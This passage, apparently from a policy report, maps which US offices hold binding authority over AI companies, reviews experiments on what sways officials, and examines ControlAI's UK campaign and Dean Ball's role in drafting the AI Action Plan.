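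A delegation occasionally protects the person who received it from being overruled. In 2013, a federal judge set aside an earlier health secretary's decision to overrule the FDA on selling an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The judge noted that the department had delegated such approvals to the FDA without keeping any right to intervene.

### The powers of each office

The table covers the powers that matter most for AI. Career officials here include those in Schedule Policy/Career.

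| Office | Main legal source | What it can order | Who signs | Who can reverse it | Can a career official hold the power by delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Article II and statutes that name the president | Agencies to act; companies only where a statute allows it | The president | Courts, Congress, a later president | Not directly |
| Commerce Secretary and BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Companies to get a licence, by general rule or individual letter | The secretary, the head of BIS or a delegate | The secretary, the president, Congress; courts on narrow grounds | Yes |
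| Budget office (OMB) | Budget law, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and executive orders | Agencies to follow its terms when they use or buy AI | The director | The president, Congress, a later director | Some of it, such as releasing funds |
| Defense Department | Procurement law | Contract terms; exclusion of risky suppliers | Contracting officers for contracts; the secretary or a senior acquisition official for exclusions | The secretary, the president, courts | Yes for contracts, rarely for exclusions |
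| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies to supply information or stop unfair or deceptive practices | Commissioners, after a vote | Courts, a later vote | Only minor powers |
| OSTP | A 1976 statute on science policy | Nothing outside its own office | The director signs advice | The president | It has no binding power to delegate |
| CAISI | Commerce's general powers over standards and measurement | Nothing; it tests models that companies agree to share | Its head or another Commerce official | The Commerce Secretary | It has no binding power to delegate |
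| Congress | Article I | Everyone, by statute; witnesses, by subpoena | The president signs bills; committee chairs usually sign subpoenas | Courts, a later Congress | Staff have no vote |

### The president and the White House offices

An executive order binds the executive branch, but it can bind companies only if a statute supports it. The reporting rule in Joe Biden's AI order, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation. The order of June 2026 cites no such statute. Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licensing system without one.

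The same limit applies to the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on federal agencies to sue states and attach conditions to grants. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step the agencies took.

Another statute (3 U.S.C. 301) lets the president delegate legal powers to agency heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, but not to White House advisers who are neither. OSTP's director is Senate-confirmed and could receive such powers, but the office's own statute gives it only advisory and coordinating duties.

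The budget office can decide more, although its orders go to agencies. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, signed a memo requiring agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets benefits, or stop using it. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard in writing, and a career executive can hold that post. The budget office can also influence companies through government purchasing. In December 2025 it told agencies to require that the language models they buy be ideologically neutral. A company that refuses these terms loses the sale.

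The office's power over other agencies' regulations comes from executive orders. An agency generally cannot publish a significant rule until the office has finished reviewing it. The reviewers are mostly career staff, who can question a draft for months but have no authority to issue the rule themselves.

### Export rules, licences and letters at Commerce

Commerce has the most direct legal power over AI companies. The 2018 export law lets it require a licence before anyone sends a controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by publishing a rule, but a regulation also allows the bureau to tell one company privately, "individually by specific notice", that it needs a licence. To do so, the bureau must see an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain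 other countries.

Lawyers call these "is-informed" letters. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Fewer people have to agree to them than to an ordinary licence decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to sign off on them (S&P Global, 2026).

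In June 2026 Commerce used such a letter on AI models for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two models without a licence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law goes so far. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in named countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. Someone who types a question and reads the answer also never receives the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training), so it is hard to call this a "release" of the technology. Commerce could reply that rivals can train a copy on a model's answers, but its own rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreign national as an export,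 even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. A lawsuit had challenged it a week earlier. The 2018 law makes future letters harder to challenge in court because it exempts export decisions from the statute under which courts normally review agencies. Challengers have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution.

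Career officials have exercised important parts of this authority. The regulation on military intelligence that Lutnick's letter cited dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Matthew Borman signed that rule as a deputy assistant secretary, a post he held as a career official under presidents of both parties. If Erickson and Berry are right about who may issue rules, the regulation is open to the same challenge as the FDA's rules.

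Disputed licence applications give a career official a more regular chance to make decisions. When Commerce, State, Defense and Energy disagree about an application, the chair of an interagency committee rules on it. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair, who can be a career official. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of political appointees, and the case can then go to the cabinet and the president. If nobody appeals, the chair's decision stands. Very few posts open to a career official carry this much formal authority over AI chips, and the chair keeps it only while more senior people are content with the results.

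A legal power can matter more than a policy role. According to the Brennan Center, the June executive order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge of designing classified tests for new models, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. Ten days after the order, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under a statute that none of those three agencies administers.

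When the House committee asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of the models, Kessler said that assessment was the responsibility of another part of Commerce, CAISI. A CAISI tester may therefore supply the finding that a binding letter is based on, but cannot send the letter or stop the secretary from sending one that goes beyond the finding.

The power to send letters also pressures companies to follow the voluntary testing framework. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure, but a company that declines to share a model breaks no law until Commerce uses one of its existing legal powers.

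### Contracts at Defense and votes at the FTC

Military contracting gives formal authority to quite junior people. A contracting officer, often a career civil servant below the senior ranks, holds a written warrant to sign contracts that bind the government, usually up to a stated value. An AI contract can specify what the military may do with a model and what data the company may keep. Lawyers review these terms and superiors set the policy, which limits the officer's choices, but the department cannot simply bypass the role.

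Excluding a supplier is a more senior decision. The main statute (10 U.S.C. 3252) lets the secretary keep a company that creates a supply-chain risk out of sensitive military systems. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and may delegate the power no lower than the top acquisition officials, who are normally political appointees. Courts can still intervene. When the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, a federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center.

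The FTC can issue binding regulations, hear its own cases against companies and sue in federal court. Its commissioners decide by vote, and the law reserves some steps for them. For example, only a commissioner can sign a demand that a company hand over documents. Career managers can close some investigations on their own, so staff have more formal power to end a case than to begin one.

Until this year, the president could dismiss commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts. Commissioners keep their votes and legal powers, but one who wants to pursue an AI company that the president favours now risks dismissal. The Court did not decide whether similar reasoning applies to inferior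 officers. The dissenting justices asked what would become of civil servants who exercise some executive power, a group that would include people with delegated authority.

### Congress and its staff

Of the offices in the table, only Congress could create an independent body to license advanced models, give CAISI's tests legal force or take powers away from BIS. Both chambers must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Under *Buckley*, Congress cannot appoint the people who would enforce the law, but it can require Senate confirmation for them, and it controls their budget.

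Members of Congress have little formal authority outside that process. In October 2025 four committee chairs wrote to BIS about risks in several sectors, including chipmaking equipment. By the following July BIS had not acted, and a congressman asked Kessler why, according to S&P Global. A committee can subpoena testimony or documents, but it cannot order BIS to issue a rule.

Committee staff draft the bills that set out which official can make a decision. If a bill lets "the Secretary" restrict an AI model, the secretary can usually delegate that decision to a career official, unless the bill forbids delegation, as the law on FTC document demands does. If Congress passes the bill, the staff member who drafted that clause can affect who holds formal authority for decades.

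## Experiments and surveys on what sways officials

People who cannot sign a rule or vote on a bill can still try to persuade those who can. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this in field experiments. They choose at random which officials hear from voters, donors or experts, then compare how the groups behave. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the message and not from what the officials already thought.

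### Telling politicians what voters want

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson's *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports one of the best-known trials, which they ran in New Mexico. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than the ones who received nothing.

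This is good evidence that public opinion can change how officials use formal authority, because each vote counted towards a law. But New Mexico's lower house has only 70 members, so one changed vote in a group of 35 moves the percentage by almost three points. The state's legislators were also unpaid and had little staff, so they probably knew less about local opinion than a US senator does.

Legislators who received the results may have told colleagues who did not, which would hide part of the effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) allowed for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large as the original estimate. A year later, Coppock reported that a coding error had affected the 2015 results, so the original estimate is safer to rely on.

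Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), they estimated that these contacts raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

Members of Congress have far more staff than state legislators, but their senior staff often misjudge public opinion too. In 2016 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides how many people in their district or state supported each of five policies. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), they compared the answers of 101 aides with estimates from large public surveys. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks for gun sales, yet 92 per cent of the aides guessed too low for their own area.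 Aides who had more contact with business groups tended to make bigger mistakes. Only about a tenth of the aides the researchers approached took part, and those who did may not be typical.

Having a good poll may not be enough to correct these mistakes and gain influence. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of opinion in their districts. Despite repeated reminders, only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did judged opinion no more accurately afterwards. Butler and Nickerson's legislators may have paid attention because the results they received concerned an upcoming vote.

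Politicians also influence voters. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who wrote to constituents about issues on which they disagreed. The letters moved constituents towards the legislator's view. A politician who seems to be following the polls on AI may therefore have helped shape the opinions those polls measure.

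### Donors and experts

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get meetings more easily. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the visitors in 12.5 per cent of the offices that knew about the donations, and in 2.4 per cent of those that did not. Visitors identified as donors were also between three and four times as likely to meet someone from a wider group of senior staff.

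These percentages rest on about eight meetings in one group and three in the other, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Both groups rarely reached anyone senior. In a later summary, Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors must get even better access, since the offices did not know the donors in the experiment. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also did not test whether a meeting changes a vote, and the access donors gained did not bind officials to do anything.

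Experts offer knowledge instead of money. Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) reported an experiment in a state legislature that randomly assigned legislators to receive briefings on pending bills. Briefed legislators were more likely to co-sponsor the bills, though co-sponsoring is only a public statement of support. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) used two such experiments to show that legislators take cues from colleagues, so a good briefing may also influence legislators the expert never met.

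Expert advice has changed executive decisions in at least one large trial. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes on time, which raised the chance that a municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points. Few proposals for regulating AI companies are as easy to adopt as these letters, which a mayor can order without asking a legislature and which cost little and annoy no powerful interest group.

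### Whose preferences match policy

Experiments can show that a message changed one vote, but not whether the public usually gets what it wants. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to find that out in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated the separate effects of support from middle-income people, support from people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups.

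Moving each measure from its lowest value (0) to its highest (1) raised the predicted probability of adoption by 76 percentage points for affluent people, 56 points for interest groups and only 3 points for people on middle incomes. The 3-point increase could easily be due to chance. Many newspapers reported these results as proof that the United States is an oligarchy.

The main statistical objection to Gilens and Page's study is that rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was about 0.78, which makes it hard to tell whose support mattered. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir simulated cases in which middle-income people had influence and found that Gilens and Page's method could miss it. The model in the original study also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in which policies the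 government adopted.

*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the rich and middle-income groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle-income group on 47 per cent. Gilens and Page had partly anticipated this objection, writing that if ordinary people win only because richer people happen to agree with them, that is "democracy by coincidence", and ordinary people will lose when the agreement ends. The data cannot show which group has the power when the two agree, as they did on most of the proposals.

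Gilens and Page also report a simpler finding that matters more for AI and does not depend on separating the income groups. When about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. American institutions make it easier to stop a law than to pass one, so popular proposals often fail, and popular opposition to a new law is more likely to succeed.

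### Polls on AI and the vote of 99 to 1

Public support for AI regulation has been around that 80 per cent level. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. In a January 2025 YouGov poll in Britain, 87 per cent said they would support making developers prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, paid for the poll.

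People can support a law without caring much about it. When Gallup asked Americans during 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 1 per cent or fewer named advances in computers or technology. In a congressional district where 300,000 people vote, 1 per cent is 3,000 people, and most of them would vote for the same party anyway. The issue may have risen in the ranking since, because AI agents breached government systems in 2026. But Congress was still not treating AI regulation as urgent that autumn. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step on AI Congress might plausibly take before the midterms was a weak measure on consumers' electricity costs.

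The clearest success for popular opinion came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from the budget bill. The House had passed the bill with a ten-year ban. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the ban so that states would risk losing federal money if they regulated AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a weaker five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether. The budget became law without it.

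Opposition therefore stopped a binding decision. But the senators were less united than the margin suggests, since Cruz also voted for removal once the ban had clearly lost. It is also unclear whose opposition mattered. Polls showed opposition to the ban, but 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also opposed it, and they stood to lose power themselves. Blackburn had a vote, a Tennessee industry to protect and, like every Republican senator, some leverage from the party's narrow majority, none of which a campaigner citing the same polls had.

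Supporters of a ban soon tried again. In November, Republicans were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too, and the president turned to the December executive order against state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

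Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but Congress has still not overridden the states. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm gains, though those gains could also lead to a federal standard. So far, popular opposition has helped to keep a ban out of federal law, but popular support has not produced a federal law on AI safety. This is roughly what we would expect from Gilens and Page's figures.

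### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that could overpower any person, company or country. Its British campaign shows how much people can achieve without holding office. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began writing to legislators in December 2024, offering to brief them. It asks them to sign a short statement, printed in its *Campaign Statement*, that calls superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

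*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare this conflict of interest. About three staff members did the outreach, and roughly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's campaign home page, *Superintelligent AI*, listed the total as "over 125" in August, the latest count available.

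The success rate of about one in two is not comparable with the experimental results, because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, and ControlAI had no randomly chosen group to compare them with. lgonza judges the campaign by comparing it with eight other British ones, three of which are shown in the table.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Support | Time taken | Change in law |
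|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 legislators, 93 of them at Westminster | 16 months | None so far |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About five and a half years | None so far |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Parliament later approved a referendum, which had many other causes |
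| The Big Ask | Binding national climate targets | 412 MPs | Three and a half years | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI gathered names faster than most of these campaigns, but its Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign had the support of 64 per cent of MPs, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs, and a government willing to introduce the bill.

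ControlAI's supporters have used their seats to propose laws, which campaigners cannot do themselves. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The House had not considered the proposal by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). In September the government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

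That month Sobel also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up too. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, and the government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel's was due for its main debate on 13 November, but MPs apparently did not debate it then. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for the next day as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP due to lead it, had signed ControlAI's statement. A debate of this kind lets backbenchers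 press the government but cannot change the law.

The government has moved somewhat closer to the campaign's position. On 19 October it proposed its own addition to the cybersecurity bill to help it investigate how AI causes security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the addition would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 30 November Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year, one of the requests in the September letter. The bill had still not become law.

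ControlAI may deserve some of the credit, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham's warning drew on conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. A recent attack on the welfare department, which Burnham thought was probably carried out with the help of AI tools, had also made the subject urgent. The campaign has produced statements, bills and debates, but no binding decision can yet be traced to it.

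One reason may be that ControlAI has mostly met people who do not make the decisions. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers meet companies for many ordinary reasons, and the count does not cover what anyone agreed to. But the British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a campaign that wins over backbenchers still has to persuade ministers or make them fear losing votes.

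### Agencies, larger requests and longer periods

Nearly all of these experiments concern legislators, who, unlike a career official at BIS, have voters and donors to please. The Brazilian trial comes closer to that official's position. So does *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, which followed up 73 experiments that 30 American cities had run on their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27 per cent of cases, and strong results did little to raise that rate. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change if it altered a letter they already sent than if it required a new one. If federal agencies behave similarly, an analyst who can fit a proposal into a rule already under way may achieve more than one who has better evidence but no such rule to add it to.

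The requests in the experiments were also small. A legislator risks little by holding a meeting or co-sponsoring a minor bill, whereas a vote to license AI models would anger companies that can fund an opponent. ControlAI's figures suggest that support shrinks quickly as the request grows. 125 legislators signed its statement, but only 11 MPs co-sponsored the shutdown power. Some of that drop occurred because peers and members of the devolved legislatures could not co-sponsor a proposal in the Commons.

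Most of the trials measured outcomes within weeks or months, which is too short to capture the trust an adviser earns over several years or the reputation that Carpenter's bureau chiefs built over decades. Long-term influence could be much stronger than these results imply, or it could vanish when the official who trusts the adviser leaves. Nobody has compared influence with formal authority experimentally. That would require choosing applicants at random for posts with the power to sign decisions, then following both those chosen and those turned away for years, and governments are unlikely to fill senior posts at random.

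## What former officials say about their own influence

Most of what outsiders know about the trust an adviser earns inside an office comes from former advisers describing their own experience. In AI policy, one of the most detailed accounts is from Dean Ball, who spent about four months at OSTP in 2025. He says he was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House published that July. OSTP cannot give orders outside its own office, so anything Ball achieved there depended on influence. A year later, White House officials told a newspaper that he had exaggerated his part.

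### How Ball came to write the plan

In November 2024, before he joined the government, Ball published a roadmap for how the incoming administration could take AI safety seriously. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, credits OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, with getting him the job. That fits Ball's departure message, quoted by MeriTalk, in which he thanked Kratsios "for the opportunity".

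Ball also had to satisfy the White House personnel office. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an exit interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, he recalled that the office's questions tested more than loyalty. Candidates had to work out where the president would stand on a subject he had probably never discussed, such as legal liability for AI, and argue convincingly for their answer. Such screening favours people whose aims match the president's. In the Aghion–Tirole model, these people often get their way but rarely change the result.

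The president had ordered an AI plan in the first days of his term and OSTP was leading the writing, but the job of drafting it was still open when Ball arrived in mid-April. He wrote a first draft in about two weeks because he had done most of the research before he joined and nobody yet wanted much of his time. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he recalls having 20 or 30 minutes for each request on his first day, about ten by the second week, and five at most by the end of the first month. The requests included approving speeches, preparing for foreign delegations and advising a department on unspent money. Someone who arrived without a plan in mind would have had little time to develop one.

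Ball told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about 75 per cent the same as the final text. The next two and a half months were spent getting other people to agree to it.

### Getting the agencies to agree

Officials call an agency's consent to a text "clearance". Normally the White House circulates a whole draft for clearance, and every agency with a stake in it can comment on any part. Ball thought this would invite stray objections from career staff he did not know, make leaks more likely and take months, so he split up the plan.

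The plan has three parts, each with about a dozen objectives, and each objective has a paragraph of explanation and a list of recommended actions. Ball sent each agency only the objectives that named it or related to its work. An agency named in just one of an objective's five actions got all five, so that its staff could see the context. The Commerce Department got nearly the whole plan because so many actions involved it. Ball estimates that this meant between 20 and 40 separate negotiations at once. The other White House offices saw the complete text about a month before publication. The agencies saw it only at the end, and Ball asked them to clear only their own parts.

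Ball prepared for the negotiations by visiting agencies in person, on the advice of a former official, and by using AI to predict their objections. When two agencies asked for conflicting changes, whoever controlled the draft had to choose between them, and Ball controlled it for most of the process. Splitting up the text probably strengthened his position, since few agencies could see enough of the plan to join forces against it.

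The public submitted more than 10,000 comments. Ball found a small number extremely useful, especially specific proposals on power for data centres, a subject he was still learning about. Dairy farmers' groups raised questions he had never considered, but the plan has no section on agriculture because he did not find enough proposals he was sure about. Outside comments were therefore most likely to influence the plan when they made specific proposals on a subject where the drafter knew he needed help.

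Ball could design this process himself because the plan did not require anyone to do anything. It uses "should" for what agencies do, never "shall". The president also signed several executive orders when he launched the plan on 23 July. Ball led the drafting of those too, but they had more legal force and had to go through the usual review by agencies and lawyers.

### What he could not settle

Ball did not control what the plan said on some of the most important questions. After leaving, he argued for a worldwide licensing rule that would keep most AI computing power in the United States. The plan contains no such rule because, he explained, BIS writes its own rules. It calls for better enforcement of whatever chip controls exist and suggests exploring ways to verify where chips are.

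The plan also has little on how to govern advanced AI, the subject Ball worked on before and after his time in government. He left proposals out himself, so nobody needed to overrule him on them. He gave two reasons in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Much of what he wanted needed new laws, and the plan covered only what the executive branch could already do. He also described a "tough Overton window within the admin", meaning that his colleagues would take only a narrow range of ideas seriously.

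Some of Ball's influence came from events he had nothing to do with. In late May, Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, which had shared much of the work on technology. Its unfinished AI business passed to OSTP, and so to Ball. He thought the change made OSTP stronger within the White House but somewhat weaker against the departments, because a cabinet secretary finds it harder to resist a united White House when the council is part of it.

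Ball had expected to need the title of special assistant to the president, but found that a promotion would not have helped him much. Below the top rank, assistant to the president, he said "No one cares" about titles. People wanted to know who would be useful in the meeting.

### Why he left before agencies carried it out

Ball announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after the launch. He told Statecraft that he was good at explaining ideas, but that the next stage needed people who knew particular agencies well. For example, the plan asks the intelligence agencies to track China's leading AI companies. Understanding how language models work does not help anyone get those agencies to act, and Ball had barely worked with them.

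He says that when an agency stalls, White House staff first try to resolve the problem with the agency directly. If that fails, they need someone senior to take their side, which in practice means calling the chief of staff. Deadlines help, and a scheduled presidential speech about the project helps more. All of this depends on senior people continuing to care.

Ball also thought the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas, because he could not publish a half-formed proposal and let critics improve it. Advisers who remain for years tend to settle into a position and defend it, and he worried that if he stayed, he might ignore a newcomer's good idea because the newcomer was a rival.

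It is hard to tell whether Ball's departure set the plan back. In June 2026 he guessed that the government had done 30 to 40 per cent of it. His estimate includes classified work, so outsiders cannot fully check it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and finds that agencies have responded with actions ranging from requests for information to new standards and grants. Some of these actions achieve much more than others, and some would have happened without the plan. Ball noticed agencies citing the plan to support projects that it did not directly call for.

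He told The Cognitive Revolution that career officials and junior or mid-level appointees have read the plan and are carrying it out quite well, but that cabinet secretaries facing a crisis do not stop to consult it. His main example is the sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which he thought contradicted the plan's aim of spreading American AI around the world. If he is right, a strategy document guides officials who are looking for instructions much more effectively than it guides the people who give them.

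### The dispute over his role

Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team on long-term policy. By then he had publicly attacked the administration several times, calling the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk "a psychotic power grab" and writing that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported in July that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, were criticising his views on regulation.

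The New York Post then ran an article headed "OpenAI risks White House relationship with hiring of ‘nuisance’ AI policy executive", which Ground News lists in *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*. According to SmarterX, a company that covers AI for businesses, three White House officials told the Post that Ball had exaggerated his role in the plan. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, and one called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". SmarterX reports that Ball dismissed the criticism with jokes.

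The officials' description conflicts with Ball's less than it appears to. Junior and mid-level staff write much of what governments publish, and colleagues can ignore a drafter's ideas but still leave the drafting to him. Ball places himself only slightly higher, at "mid-senior level". In the 2025 essay, long before the quarrel, he wrote that he was not the plan's sole author, "not by a mile", though he had drafted it from start to finish.

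The evidence favours Ball's claim that he was the plan's drafter throughout. He said so publicly within weeks of leaving, when his former colleagues were on good terms with him and could easily have corrected him. MeriTalk reported at the time that he had played a large role. The Revolving Door Project, which has no wish to flatter him, calls him the plan's main drafter, although it profiles "villains" and may like them to be important. These outlets may all have relied on Ball or OSTP. Three anonymous officials dispute his claim, but they were angry with him about other things, and SmarterX's summary of their complaint names nobody else as the drafter.

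The officials may still be right that he mattered less than people assume. Another drafter working for the same president would probably have written a plan for American dominance in AI, with more data centres, more exports and fewer rules. The best test would be to compare the April draft with the final text and with what each agency asked for. OSTP's records are open to freedom of information requests, but agencies can usually withhold drafts.

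The quarrel shows how quickly insiders can lose their standing. In *Do you know Ball?*, Hayes quotes an official who told Business Insider that Ball was "no longer trusted by the administration". That was about a year after Ball had been central to its AI policy. Ball says he would have resigned over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic if he had still been in government, so he would have left his job anyway.

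### Tom Kalil's rules, and where they stop working

Tom Kalil, second-in-command at OSTP under Barack Obama, had reached similar conclusions about how to get policies adopted from an office without power. Statecraft's interviewer recalls that Kalil wrote his principles on a whiteboard. One was "Own the paper", because whoever controls the document controls the project. Another was to keep solving other people's problems, so that White House colleagues think of you first when they have one.

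Ball's account supports both rules. He tried to settle the main points privately before a meeting, so that attendees only had to confirm them and work through the details. To do that, he had to find someone helpful in each agency and learn what that person, their team and their leaders wanted. His first such meeting was "a disaster", and a more experienced colleague rescued it.

Ball and Kalil served in rival administrations and recommend the same methods, which is some evidence that the methods work. But their accounts are not independent, because people in their circle have been teaching each other the same lessons for years. Ball prepared for the job by talking to former OSTP staff from every administration since Bill Clinton's second term, and Kalil came up with the original idea for Statecraft.

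They also worked in different White Houses. Former staff told Ball that OSTP had about 150 people under Biden, compared with 25 or 30 when Ball was there. He says White House staff heavily influenced the Biden administration's export controls on chips, while his own colleagues generally left such rules to the Commerce Department. The president Ball served preferred to govern through cabinet secretaries he knew well. An adviser who followed all of Kalil's rules could therefore have shaped a binding chip rule under Biden but only a list of recommendations under the next president.

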